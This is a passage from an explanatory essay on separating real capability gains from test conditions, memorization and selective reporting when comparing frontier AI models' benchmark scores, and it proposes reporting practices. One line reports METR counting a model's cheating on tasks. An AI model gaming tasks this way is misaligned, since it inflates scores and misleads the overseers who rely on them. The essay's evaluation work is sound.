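The lead on Pro is more convincing, because the flawed problems cast much less doubt on the score. Some of that lead is probably real, but the faulty tests, the possibility of looking up answers and the mismatch in Anthropic's chart make 24.4 points an unreliable measure of its size.

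Mythos Preview's lead is smallest on Multilingual among the four SWE-bench tests. In the worst case consistent with Anthropic's summary, the memorization filter reduces that lead from 9.5 to 6.0 points. With about 250 problems left, a 6.0-point lead is only 1.8 times the standard error if we treat the two models' scores as unpaired, so chance could still explain it.

Mythos Preview's largest lead over Opus 4.6, 31.9 points, was on SWE-bench Multimodal, but Anthropic did not apply the memorization filter to that test. Anthropic ran the test with an internal harness, and Mythos Preview's score varied from 56.4 to 61.4 percent between runs. The newer Mythos 5 scored 54.9 percent, lower than Mythos Preview in any of those runs, although it beat Mythos Preview on the other three SWE-bench tests. Anthropic doesn't explain the drop, and a change in the harness could have contributed.

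The strongest evidence against memorization as a general explanation comes from tests other than SWE-bench. Mythos Preview kept its score on rewritten CharXiv questions, did far better than Opus 4.6 on new competition problems, and completed a private cyber range. These results don't show how much memorization helped on any one coding test, but they make it very unlikely that Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6 mainly by remembering answers.

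## Which tests separate a capability gain from a fit to the battery?

To measure how much of an unreleased model's lead carries over to new questions, testers have to give both models those questions in the same harness.

Suppose a developer reports 75 percent for an unreleased model and 50 percent for its released one. An outside tester reruns the released model in the harness the developer used for the unreleased model, and it scores 58. The tester then writes new questions on the same skill, called *fresh items*, and runs both models on them in that harness. The released model scores 55 and the unreleased one 64.

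| Items and harness | Released model | Unreleased model | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard items, each model in its own harness | 50 | 75 | 25 |
| Standard items, both in the new harness | 58 | 75 | 17 |
| Fresh items, both in the new harness | 55 | 64 | 9 |

The lead falls by 8 points when both models use the same harness, and by another 8 when the questions are new:

25 = 8 (conditions) + 8 (fit to the test) + 9 (carries over)

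The released model scored 3 points lower on the fresh items than on the original ones, and the unreleased model scored 11 points lower. Only the 8-point difference between those drops had widened the gap between their original scores.

This split assumes that the fresh items are as hard as the standard ones, that no test ceiling affects the scores, and that the harness helps both models equally. If the fresh items are harder, some of the lost points are due to difficulty rather than fit. But difficulty alone can't explain the scores in this example. The unreleased model fell from 75 to 64 percent, a drop of 0.52 in log-odds. The same drop would have taken the released model from 58 to 45 percent, but it fell only to 55.

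If wrong answer keys stop any model from scoring above 75 on the standard items, the unreleased model's real advantage there may be more than 17 points, in which case the subtraction gives too low an estimate of fit to the battery. The harness's effect on the unreleased model is also unknown, because the tester measured it only on the released model. If the harness helps the unreleased model more, the 8 points attributed to conditions would depend on which model was tested, as they did for Astra and Sol.

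Chance also limits the precision of these estimates. With 500 items in each set, and treating the scores as independent, the standard error is about 3 points for the lead on fresh items and 4.3 points for the estimate of fit. The second is larger because it combines four scores, each with its own error. The 9-point lead is therefore unlikely to be luck, but the 8 points of fit could be anywhere from about zero to 16.

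The 9-point advantage carries over only to new questions in the same format. A model that has just had more practice with that format would keep this advantage unless testers fine-tuned both models equally on the task.

### Writing new questions

The best-known test of this kind is now dated, but it was built with unusual care over difficulty. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a private counterpart to GSM8K with 1,205 new problems. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to write a new one with a given number of solution steps. Other people then solved it without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed every review. The team then removed more to keep the answers about as large as those in GSM8K,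 because models tend to struggle with bigger numbers.

To check that the two sets matched, the researchers showed people four GSM8K problems and one new one and asked them to find the odd one out. They picked correctly 21.8 percent of the time, barely above the 20 percent expected from guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

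The worst models lost up to 8 percent in accuracy on the new problems. Models in the Phi and Mistral families lost accuracy at almost every size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models lost little or none. Overfit models could still have some skill, as Phi-2 lost 6 percent but solved more than half of the new problems.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the strongest models had learned enough arithmetic to solve new problems even if they had seen the old ones. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting, and it seems unlikely that the company had cleaned the training data for that model alone.

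A private test works only while its questions stay private. To test commercial models, the team had to send its questions to the companies' servers. The team believed companies don't usually train on such material, but kept back a few extra problems in case they did. The risk is harder to avoid with an unreleased model, because the developer usually controls the only copy.

Secret tests also require readers to trust the tester. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes using each test once and then publishing it. Its program, ArxivRoll, builds a new test every six months from recent scientific papers. The model being tested must put shuffled sentences in order, fill in missing ones or choose the passage that comes next. Across 32 versions of the computer science test generated from the same papers, the standard deviation of one model's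 score was below 1 point.

ArxivRoll measures overestimation by dividing the difference between a model's public and private scores by the average of the two. In the invented example, this gives 0.16 for the unreleased model and 0.05 for the released one. But ArxivRoll's private questions are about the order and content of sentences, while a public mathematics test requires solutions, so a model can do better on one than the other without having memorized anything.

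Even questions on the same subject can differ in difficulty. *AusClinBench* (2026) tests knowledge of Australian clinical policy with 30 public and 112 private questions. On average, 28 models scored 3.8 points lower on the public questions. Memorization would have raised the public scores, so the public questions were probably harder, and that difference could have hidden a gain of a few points from memorization.

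### Using questions newer than the model

Testers don't need to keep questions secret if the questions were written after the model was trained. *LiveK12Bench* (2026) collects new school exams for this purpose. In one experiment, all five models scored higher on exams from around June 2025 than on exams from 2026. The difference was smallest for Claude Opus 4.6, at 3.0 points, and largest for a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, at 7.0 points. Opus 4.6's lead over the Qwen model was thus 4 points larger on the newer exams. The smaller model could have memorized some of the older questions, but the newer exams could also have been harder in a way that hurt the weaker model more.

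Exam results from people can help separate these explanations. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) uses exams from Vietnam's education ministry, which also publishes the distribution of candidates' marks. If a new exam is harder, candidates' marks should fall too, so a tester can use them to adjust for difficulty. After that adjustment, models did not score significantly lower on the 2026 exams than on the 2025 exams across ten subjects. The paper treats this as a null result, not as proof that the models had never seen the 2025 exams.

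*InteractBench* (2026) checks whether scores fall suddenly as older programming problems drop out of the average. It found no such drop for six model configurations, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. This makes it less likely that one batch of leaked problems produced the scores, but a gradual decline could still come from memorization or rising difficulty.

A fair comparison of the two models needs questions published after both were trained. A question published between the two training runs could be in the unreleased model's training data but not in the released model's, so it can inflate the unreleased model's lead.

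A new question can also have an answer that is already in the model's training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) gives the example of a test that asks a model to predict from older evidence which gene causes a condition. If the training data includes the gene's later discovery, the model only has to recall the answer. New word problems may also follow a familiar template. Models that did well on such problems often failed when researchers changed the names and numbers or added an irrelevant clause.

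### Rewriting old questions

Rewriting a question can preserve the skill it tests while removing the wording that a model may have memorized. For code, testers can check part of this automatically. Chen and colleagues kept a reordered or rewritten software project only if its previously passing tests still passed and the bug remained.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, examined how well rewriting reveals memorization. They used answers from 47 public models and from 74 versions of Llama 2 that other researchers had fine-tuned with known amounts of contamination. Their measure is

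memorization signal = (original − rewritten, tested model) − (original − rewritten, clean model)

Comparison with a clean model is essential because rewriting can change how hard the questions are. On HellaSwag, rewriting made the questions harder, and even models without deliberate contamination scored about 21 points lower on them. A tester who ignored this would have concluded that every model had memorized the test.

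With the correction, the signal averaged 18.7 points for models trained on the original test questions and −1.2 points for the two trained only on legitimate practice material. The check failed for models trained on the rewritten questions, whose signal was −9.1 points. Testing on newly generated questions detected those models. After the same kind of correction, they scored 33.4 points higher on the rewritten questions than on the new ones.

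Among the public models, only 3 of 188 model-test pairs showed a clear advantage on the original wording when checked against both the rewritten and the new questions. Ranking the 47 models by their rewritten scores gave almost the same order as ranking them by their original scores, with a rank correlation of 0.997.

This is reassuring about rankings but gives little evidence about the size of a lead. In the invented example, the unreleased model comes first on both sets of questions, but its lead falls from 17 points to 9. Models of very different ability will also stay in mostly the same order even if individual scores change a lot. All 47 models date from the Llama 3 generation or earlier, and among the four newer base models in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, removing credit for leaked items changed the order.

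Results for newer coding models are mixed. On SWE-bench Verified, *BenchChecker* (2026) found that the effect of contamination on the share of bugs fixed shrank from 42.5 percent for 2023 models to 5.2 percent for 2025 models. Models with higher published scores also lost less. But the recent models Chen and colleagues tested still did worse on disguised projects.

### Checking individual items

*Measurement invariance* means that two systems of equal ability have an equal chance on each item:

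P(correct on item i | ability θ, system A) = P(correct on item i | ability θ, system B)

*Position* (2025), a paper against giving AI systems tests designed for people, argues that comparisons between populations are valid only if test-takers of equal ability have the same chance of answering a question correctly. A memorized question violates this condition because a model that has seen the answer is more likely to answer correctly than its ability would suggest.

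Model families of similar ability often differ on individual questions, however, even without evidence of memorization. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) sorted models into ten bands of ability and compared families within each band. Relative to Llama models of similar ability, the chance of a correct answer differed noticeably on 42.9 percent of questions for Mixtral models, 44.9 percent for Solar models and 30.2 percent for Yi models. These families may have learned different subjects from different training data. Such a difference is therefore a reason to investigate a question, and the overall lead may depend on how many questions the test asks on each subject.

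Item results can show whether a gain is concentrated. In the invented example, suppose that 100 of the 500 standard items come from one public archive:

| Items | Released model solves | Unreleased model solves | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from the archive | 46 | 95 | 49 |
| 400 others | 244 | 280 | 9 |
| All 500 | 290 | 375 | 17 |

The new model leads by 9 points both outside the archive and on the fresh items, so the fit probably came from the archive. The tester should choose which groups of questions to compare before looking at the results, because picking out the questions on which the new model improved most can make a gain look concentrated. The new model might instead have acquired a skill that the archive tests, and fresh questions testing that skill would show whether it has.

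This method can miss contamination that affects every item equally. A model that has memorized the whole test looks like a more capable model because no item stands out. The method also requires results for each item, which developers seldom publish.

Anthropic tested whether models could exploit flaws in the Firefox browser, giving each model five attempts starting from each of 50 crash categories. Mythos Preview far outscored Opus 4.6, but almost every successful attempt relied on the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed both bugs and repeated the test, Mythos Preview still led. It exploited four distinct bugs overall, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, and did so unreliably. The lead therefore did not depend entirely on the two removed bugs, although four bugs in one browser are still a narrow sample of hacking skill.

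### Does a gain on one test predict gains on others?

If AI models have something like a general ability, a real improvement on one test should usually show up on others. Researchers look for such an ability with factor analysis and related methods, which estimate how much of the variation in scores across many tests a single underlying quantity could explain.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one component explained 90 percent of the variation among 19 models on five tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75 percent among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Two earlier studies described in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* found average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73 between tests.

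Even with a factor that strong, a model can gain much more on one test than on another. If one factor explains 75 percent of the variation on every test, the correlation between any two tests is 0.75. A model two standard deviations above average on one test would be expected to score 1.5 standard deviations above average on another, with a 95 percent range from about 0.2 to 2.8.

These studies also pool models from several years. Krakauer points out that early models are bad at everything and later ones good at everything, which raises the correlations. That pattern is weaker evidence about two models released a few months apart, when one may have received extra training in programming alone.

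General ability may also explain less of the variation among models than it used to. On four tests, Krakauer's first component accounted for 92 percent of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64 percent after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The later figure comes from only four models, so it is weak evidence, though still a reason to test more widely.

### Reading how a model solved the easy questions

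Two models that both answer a question correctly may have reached the answer in different ways. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) examined whether those differences can reveal ability when scores are too close to the test ceiling to do so.

The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release and used each group to predict the abilities of the next. They treated a question as saturated if the three strongest earlier models all answered it correctly. A language model judge then compared pairs of correct solutions to those questions, one from a new model and one from an earlier model of known ability. The researchers checked the resulting estimates against the new models' performance on harder questions.

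For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, pairwise judging had an average squared error of 0.26. A baseline that assigned every new model the average ability of the earlier group had an error of 1.37, about 5.3 times as large. In the original units of ability, pairwise judging reduced the typical error from about 1.2 to 0.5. The improvement was statistically significant in coding and cybersecurity but not in science or mathematics.

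Much of the useful information was in the models' reasoning, which commercial developers usually withhold. Hiding the reasoning raised the error three- to fourfold in every field except mathematics, where the increase was not significant. Even so, judges who couldn't see it beat the baseline for all six commercial models tested on coding, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.

The method failed in mathematics when the first reasoning models in the study appeared in early 2025. Judges working from older models underestimated five of them by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The squared error was 6.20 for the reasoning models and 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period. Removing the reasoning text from the solutions roughly halved the reasoning models' error, so the unfamiliar text probably explains only part of it.

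High ability alone doesn't seem to cause the judges' errors, because in the main experiment they were no less accurate for models far stronger than any they had seen. The greater risk is that an unreleased model may have been developed in a new way, and a judge who relies on how older models solve problems could then miss a real gain. The experiment did not test deliberately contaminated models, so it doesn't show whether a judge would mistake a memorized solution for a skilful one.

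### From test scores to real work

A model that improves on fresh test items may still not improve at a particular job. Saxon and colleagues cite a Canadian court decision that held Air Canada liable for a discount its chatbot had promised against company policy. They argue that general benchmark scores could hardly have predicted this failure, but that the airline could have tested for it by having another model play difficult customers.

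Anthropic had both kinds of evidence for Mythos Preview. Its AI research suite includes tasks such as making a training program run faster. Each task has thresholds based on how many hours of human work a result is worth, and the table lists the highest one.

| Task | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a kernel, a small program for AI chips | 190× | 399× | 300× (40 hours) |
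| Forecasting error (lower is better) | 5.8 | 4.55 | below 5.3 (40 hours) |
| Speeding up language model training | 34× | 52× | above 4× (4–8 hours) |
| Training a four-legged robot | 20.96 | 30.87 | above 12 (4 hours) |
| Writing a compiler | 65.8% | 77.2% | 90% (40 hours) |
| Second internal suite | 0.612 | 0.65 | 0.6 |

Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.6 in every row and passed every threshold except the one for the compiler. But part of its lead depends on the harness. Opus 4.6 reached 427× on the kernel task in an experimental harness, compared with Mythos Preview's 399× in the standard one.

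Anthropic designed the suite to rule out dangerous ability in AI research by testing for skills that such research probably requires. A model that passes may still lack other necessary skills. Recent models pass almost all of the suite, so Anthropic no longer bases its decisions on it and reports the scores only for comparison.

Staff who had used Mythos Preview in their own work thought it was far from being able to replace Anthropic's researchers, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 people, one thought it could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four thought it had a 50 percent chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it. Its reported weaknesses included managing vague, week-long tasks, checking its own work, and understanding the organization's priorities.

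Individual failures show what the suite leaves out. In one session, a user asked the model to write a technical tutorial and twice asked it to check the facts, but still found errors. In another, the model correctly said that Anthropic's programming interface accepts two user messages in a row, then insisted that the interface rejects them. The model ran the one test call needed to settle the question only when the user asked. In both sessions, the model lacked the constant feedback that an automatically scored task provides, and the users had to notice the mistakes themselves.

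The survey is weak evidence by itself. Even if the 18 respondents were a random sample, the share of all staff who considered the model a replacement could be anywhere from under 1 to about 27 percent. Anthropic did not discuss the question with respondents this time, but it suspected that some would have changed their minds if it had, as happened with its previous model.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer made the overall judgment, drawing on conversations with employees and observations of their work. The company admits that it is "inherently difficult to make its basis legible" to outsiders. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer, and people's sense of what counts as a replacement may shift as they get used to better tools.

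Staff could find the model very useful without considering it a replacement. In another survey, they gave a wide range of estimates of how productive it made them, with a geometric mean of about four times their productivity without any AI. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the pace of its research progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. These estimates are self-reported and compare Mythos Preview with no AI, so they don't show how much more useful the model was than Opus 4.6.

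An outside test compared the two models on an unpublished task closer to real research, so neither could have memorized the solution. An early version of Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the task's five key insights, and Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement the four. They also described Mythos Preview as poor at judging its own ideas and overconfident in its conclusions, and thought the task was unusually easy to check. Five insights on one task are too few to measure the size of the lead, but Mythos Preview did better here, as it did on the research suite.

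## How should a wide margin be reported?

A developer's claim determines what it should report about a wide margin. The developer may claim that its unreleased model is better at some skill than the released one, is too weak at some dangerous task to be a threat, or will give customers better results.

A claim of progress is wrong if the gain doesn't carry over to new questions, so the developer has to rule out that the gain is specific to this test. The best evidence is a comparison of both models on new questions under the same conditions.

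A claim that a model is safe is unreliable if testers failed to bring out the model's best performance. Someone who wants to misuse the model may write better prompts, try many more times or find a way around the safeguards. Evaluators therefore need to prompt the model well, make repeated attempts and test a version without safeguards. An inflated score does less harm in a safety claim than in a claim of progress, because it makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

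A claim about a product is wrong if the developer tested something different from what customers get. To support the claim, the developer needs scores from the version on sale, with its safeguards on, at settings customers can choose and afford.

A single score can't support claims about a model's danger, the released product and progress between models, because each claim needs different test conditions. OpenAI ran Astra without its usual safeguards on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working exploits. Astra scored 100 percent and Sol 78.5 percent. These scores help in judging danger, but they don't describe the product, because the version OpenAI launched refuses to write even proof-of-concept exploits. They are also weak evidence of progress, since the models may have learned about older flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a newer ExploitBench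 from 20 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, all from the previous three months. Astra scored 39 percent on it and Sol 5.5 percent.

The right number of attempts also depends on the claim. In SRE-Bench, models must work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0 percent of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2 percent within four. The first-attempt score suits a claim about the product, but a claim that the model is safe should use the four-attempt score.

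### What a report should contain

Developers should report the following for both models where it applies, because omitting details about the released model can mislead readers about the gap as much as omitting details about the new one.

- The exact version of each model and the date of the test. Developers change models before release, as OpenAI did with o3, and one name can cover several versions. OpenAI notes that the Sol in its ordinary chat service differs slightly from the Sol in its table.
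- Who can use each model, and with which safeguards. Otherwise readers may mistake the score of a restricted model for that of a product. On two tests, the scores that OpenAI lists for Claude Fable come from Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards.
- The harness, prompts, tools, reasoning effort and cost. Readers need these to judge how much of the gap comes from the test conditions, and whether anyone would pay for the result.
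- A new run of the released model under the new model's conditions. An old score may understate what the released model can do. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, cite evidence that companies have compared their models with competitors' outdated scores.
- The number of model versions tested, the number of attempts at each question and the rule for combining them. The best of many versions owes part of its score to luck, and success within several attempts is a different measure from success on the first.
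- Exposure to the test. Readers need to know whether the developer could see the questions or answers, and whether the training included them or similar practice material.
- The number of questions and runs, and the standard error of the difference. Results for each question are better still, because outsiders can use them for a paired comparison.
- Excluded runs, the reasons for excluding them and the score under other reasonable rules. METR's estimates for Sol ranged from 11 to more than 270 hours depending on how it counted cheating.
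- Results on fresh questions, which measure how much of the lead carries over.
- Tests on which the new model gained little or nothing. These show how broad the improvement is and make selective reporting easier to spot. OpenAI's table includes some, such as LifeSciBench, where Astra led Sol by only 0.4 points.

NAAIMES also asks evaluators to record the settings they tried and discarded. If a developer tries fifty prompts for its new model and one for its old model, readers won't see the difference in effort from the final settings. The network recommends preregistration as well, in which evaluators settle their experiments and draft the report before they get access to the model. Naming the tests in advance keeps a developer from quietly dropping those with disappointing results.

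### OpenAI's changing figures for Astra

Developers should also record any changes they make after publication. In the *Fortune* article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page. OpenAI posted the page shortly after 2 p.m. on September 3, withdrew it, and posted it again that afternoon with different numbers. Some of those numbers had changed again by the next evening.

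| Test and model | First copy | Revised copy, September 3 | September 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Astra | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| Newer ExploitBench, Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

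The changes in the FrontierMath scores look large because the test has few problems. All the scores match whole numbers of problems out of 41, so each problem is worth about 2.4 percentage points. Astra led Fable 5.1 by four problems in the first copy, eight in the revised one and six on September 4. OpenAI later restored Fable 5.1's original score, which brought the lead back to four.

The hallucination rates are harder to interpret. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that OpenAI's system card gives barely any details of this test and leaves out the number of questions. If the test had 100 questions, chance could easily move Astra's rate from 4.2 to 2 percent between runs. With 2,000 questions, chance would be very unlikely to produce a change that large, and readers would have reason to look for a change in the model or the scoring.

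Sol's score on the newer ExploitBench matters most because Astra's lead is measured against it. OpenAI at first attributed the higher figure to a reasoning level that it doesn't offer Sol's customers. It later restored the lower score of 5.5 percent, but added in a note that this score was an artifact of the test's 300-turn limit, which customers using Sol's maximum setting would not face. If OpenAI is right, customers could do better than the lower score suggests.

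Astra leads Sol by 33.5 points using Sol's lower reference score and by 27.5 using the higher one. Even with only 20 flaws in the test, each lead is more than twice its standard error, so either score supports the conclusion that Astra is better. The choice of reference score matters more for a ratio, because Astra's score is about seven times Sol's lower score but about three times the higher one. OpenAI could have avoided the confusion by publishing both of Sol's scores in the table, each with its reasoning level and turn limit.

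The revisions don't show that OpenAI was trying to make Astra look better, since some of them helped competitors. For example, Fable 5.1's score on HealthBench Professional, a health test, rose from 56.6 to 58.1 percent. OpenAI said that most scores vary by a few points with the exact version, harness and run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes are common before a launch. He wants companies to report what changed in the test whenever they revise a score. Without such a record, readers needed archived copies to learn that the scores had changed.

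ARC Prize publishes the results from both harnesses and labels each one, which is clearer than OpenAI's table. The table has a footnote about the harness for Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score but none for Sol's score beside it, which came from the other harness.

OpenAI also warns on its page that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". The disclosure is useful, but readers still can't tell which effort setting produced each score or what it cost.

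### What academic papers leave out

Researchers outside the companies often omit the same details. *Frontier Lag*, an audit first posted in May 2026 and revised in September, found 112,303 records of papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched keywords about language models. Of these, 18,574 tested a named model on a task in medicine, law, coding, education, science or another applied field. The researchers could obtain and process the full text of 4,766 of those.

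Only 18.4 percent of the full-text papers stated when the test took place. Of the 524 that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 111 (21.2 percent) disclosed whether it was on. Only 2.2 percent of abstracts did so. The audit also estimates that 52.5 percent of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models the researchers tested.

A missing test date can change how far behind a tested model appears. The median paper tested a model 10.45 ECI points behind the best one publicly available at the time. Among the 746 papers that stated their test date and whose model had an ECI score, the median gap was 3.52 points. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, these gaps amount to nine months and three months. The auditors had to estimate missing dates, which may have widened the overall gap, but authors who record their dates may also be more careful to use recent models.

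*Frontier Lag* has two important limits. It excluded papers that tested only in-house or unreleased models, so its rates don't measure how well developers report their own results. It also used a language model to extract details from the papers and checked that model mainly against other language models, including on a sample of 150 papers, because a human panel for the whole collection was too expensive.

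The paper cites a smaller audit by Ko and colleagues of 159 medical papers in leading journals. Of these, 96.9 percent gave the model's version, but 49.1 percent gave the exact prompt and 6.3 percent covered web access. Authors seem to report the model's version much more reliably than the conditions that affect its score.

The auditors propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist that covers details such as the model snapshot, test date, reasoning mode, tools and prompts. They want journals to enforce it and funders to make grants conditional on it. As a sign that developers are becoming less open, they cite the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much AI companies disclose and recently fell from 58 to 40.

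### What the standards ask for

In January 2026, NIST released NIST AI 800-2, draft guidance on automated benchmark tests. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guidance is voluntary and mainly for technical staff who test AI systems. It covers how to choose benchmarks, run the tests, and analyze and report the results.

The draft tells evaluators to document their settings, estimate uncertainty and qualify their claims. It suggests that they consider publishing results for each question, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026) says the draft also recommends canary strings, unique sequences that help testers check whether a model saw the questions in training. It also mentions fixed budgets for AI agents, such as 500,000 weighted tokens, so that a model can't score higher simply by using more computation.

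Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft gives too little weight to reliability. The draft treats repeated runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, while the Princeton researchers want evaluators to run every task several times and report how much the results vary.

Their own study covered 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability improved only slightly. They measured reliability by consistency between runs, tolerance of changes such as reworded instructions, and the ability to predict failures. They call the findings preliminary, but they are a reason not to assume that a model with a much higher average score will also be more dependable as a product.

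NAAIMES builds on the NIST draft and goes further on elicitation. It recommends that evaluators keep complete logs and record the model's provider, the version of the test code and every relevant setting. Its guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results or directly address tests of AI agents, although NAAIMES says many of the practices apply to them. These omissions matter because some of the widest margins, such as Astra's on ARC-AGI-3, come from long interactive tasks.

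McCaslin and colleagues propose STREAM, a standard with 28 criteria for developers' own reports on chemical and biological misuse benchmarks. Developers should give the exact model version, the active safeguards, the elicitation techniques, the number of questions and runs, and results under alternative conditions. They should also state what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong.

These criteria suit a claim of safety but are less complete for a claim of progress. One criterion requires developers to compare the model with people or some other reference point, which they can do without rerunning their previous model. The checklist also has no separate items for the number of model versions tried, the model's exposure to the test, or results on fresh questions.

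*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some criteria are alternatives to one another, which leaves 23 to meet. Each of 16 was at least partly met by at least one report. No report met any of the other seven, which include full details of elicitation. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the companies weren't trying to follow it. But the researchers chose reports with comparatively detailed accounts of their tests, so others probably disclosed less.

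An example from Reed and colleagues shows how the choice of scoring method can hide a gain. OpenAI reported that o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59 percent on a virology test in which models had to pick one correct answer. When SecureBio, which created the test, later required models to identify all the correct answers, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. The two versions had slightly different questions, but Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have been too close to its ceiling to separate the models. A reader who saw only the first result could wrongly conclude that o3 posed no greater risk than o1.

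The European Union has a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI. NAAIMES notes that, under an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter, developers have to show that their model evaluations are reproducible and have both internal and external validity. An evaluation has internal validity if its design supports the conclusion, external validity if the result also holds in real use, and reproducibility if other evaluators can repeat the test and get a similar result.

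External validity depends partly on elicitation, because a low score is weak evidence about the danger in real use if people outside the company can get much more from the model than its testers did. However, a developer could demonstrate all three qualities by testing only its new model, so these requirements by themselves don't oblige it to rerun the test on the released model.

### The costs of disclosure

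Some secrecy protects the test, because publishing its private questions, or transcripts that contain them, would spoil the questions. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single example question to show readers what the test is like. Another approach is NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation program, in which developers volunteer their models for tests on unreleased data in a closed environment.

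To interpret a gap, readers need to know only whether the training included the test's questions or close imitations of them, and how many versions the developer tested before choosing one. Developers can disclose both without revealing the rest of their training methods, which they want to keep from competitors.

Security is a stronger reason for leaving details out. A full description of the prompts and tools that led a model to build exploits could help an attacker do the same. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give such details to an independent third party, such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that party in the public report. Readers then have to trust the third party's judgment, so it should state what it was able to check.

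Most of the remaining items take little work to report, because the developer already knows the model versions, settings, attempts and excluded runs. New questions and new runs are expensive, especially on long tasks such as ARC-AGI-3. NAAIMES does not settle what evaluators with small budgets should do first. When the margin is wide, rerunning the released model is usually the best first step, because it needs no new questions and can reveal a large effect of the test conditions.

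A partial rerun can be enough. In the earlier invented example, the new model led by 17 points on 500 questions when both models used the same harness. Using a random quarter of those questions would cut the cost by about three-quarters and double the standard error of the lead to about 6 points, but a 17-point lead would still be nearly three times its standard error. Measuring the smaller effects of the harness or of fit to the test would take more questions.

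Developers are also short of time before a launch. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template to speed up reporting. A developer that can't finish the reruns before launch can still publish the original scores, as long as it labels the conditions and doesn't present the whole gap as progress.

### A sample report

For the invented model with the 25-point lead, a short report in support of a claim of progress could read as follows:

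> Model B (build 12, unreleased) scored 75 percent on 500 standard questions. Model A (version 3, on sale) scored 50 percent at launch and 58 percent in B's harness. On 500 fresh questions in that harness, B scored 64 percent and A 55, a lead of 9 points (95 percent interval: 3 to 15). Both models ran there at high effort with safeguards off and had one attempt per question. B cost $2 per question and A $1. The developer tested four versions of B, chose one before seeing the fresh questions, and excluded no runs. B's training data included the archive that supplied 100 of the standard questions. B did no better than A on a chemistry test (61 percent against 62). These scores do not measure B's maximum ability or its performance as a product.
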